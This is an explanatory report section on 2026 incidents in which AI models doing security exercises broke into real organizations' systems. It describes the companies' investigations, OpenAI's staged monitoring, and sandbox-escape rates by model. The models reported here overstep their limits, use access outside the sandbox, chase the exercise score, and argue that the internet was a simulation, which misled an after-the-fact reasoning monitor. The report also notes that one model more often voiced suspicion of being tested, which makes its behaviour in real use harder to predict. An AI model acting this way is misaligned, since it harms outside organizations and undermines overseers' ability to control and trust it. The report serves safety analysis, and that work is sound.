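
### Unauthorized actions in 2026

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google between July and September. Many occurred during tests of the models' ability to attack computers. A company that searches more of its records and publishes more of what it finds will appear in the list more often, so the list can't be used to judge which company's models are safest.

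Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents involving four of its models. The models were doing security exercises that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In seven runs, each about 10 to 34 hours long, they gained access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic found no evidence that the models coordinated with each other, pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

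Anthropic first described the incidents it had found as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Its researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when the edits suggested more strongly that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack. A third model had stopped on its own during the real incident but continued in most of its reruns.

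Anthropic found that the models in these transcripts interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, which it calls biased reasoning, and pursued the task recklessly. In both cases, the models pursued the exercise's score instead of what the company wanted, which was to solve the exercise without harming anyone.

Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits, although its earlier system cards had described milder forms of both problems. The company had never run a test with a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

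The company's initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts that also had internet access, which contained the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases, including many from reinforcement learning. A filter for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence that the search is reliable, because a method that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Planting a few hundred artificial incidents in the records would give a much better estimate of the share the search catches.

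Anthropic also reviewed its training for the source of the biased reasoning. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more frequent during the runs, so the environments probably did not reward biased reasoning directly. The company found no single cause. Adding more environments designed to train good behavior did reduce biased reasoning in a held-out test. This is stronger evidence than the review of past runs because the researchers changed the training themselves.

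Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behavior reliably. A separate set of monitors that read the reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's false claim that everything was simulated. A second monitor that sees only the actions would not have seen that claim.

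### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to signs that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its training environments and extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses that the company considered most dangerous. OpenAI now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its more capable models, and whenever anyone uses Astra with tools.

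In OpenAI's new system, small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If a critical boundary has likely been breached, the company pages staff, who are expected to stop the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

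The stages are needed because there is so much text to check. If a training run produced ten trillion tokens and the first classifier raised one false alarm per billion tokens, there would still be 10,000 false alarms. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation for the work it covers. OpenAI has also improved its reward models to penalize unsafe behavior, and it now trains for honesty at more stages of training. These changes reduce the chance of a bad action and of missing one, but OpenAI has not published a comparison that separates their effects.

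Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents at the company as a failure of operational security combined with the two problems in the models' behavior. The company hardened its training and test environments, set requirements for outside partners and added missing tests. It also gave METR, an independent evaluation organization, access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The incidents had shown that its earlier evidence was weaker than it thought, and a company can revise a rating for that reason even if the model has not changed.

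Newer models do much better on a test of whether they stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the scenarios could not be solved from inside the sandbox. The table shows how often each model used passwords or files from outside it.

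| Model | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, although the difference between the last two models could be. But Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than earlier models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Suppose the model never escapes when it suspects a test. If it suspected one in half of the scenarios, a 3.1% overall rate would mean that it escaped in 6.2% of the others. If it suspected one in 90% of them, the rate in the others would be 31%, not far below that of Mythos 5. Anthropic could narrow this range by reporting separate escape rates for scenarios in which the model voiced suspicion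 and those in which it didn't, though a model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic has also added tests that more closely resemble the incidents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that the newest system card includes a test of whether a model will publish harmful software to public repositories. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists another report, dated October 9, 2026, on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Regular reports of this kind would make the evidence less selective if Anthropic sets the criteria for publication in advance, as it has said it will.

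At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company said no new incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, including repairing its reinforcement learning environments and training data. Before it adopts major new training methods, it will also assess whether they make its models harder to monitor.
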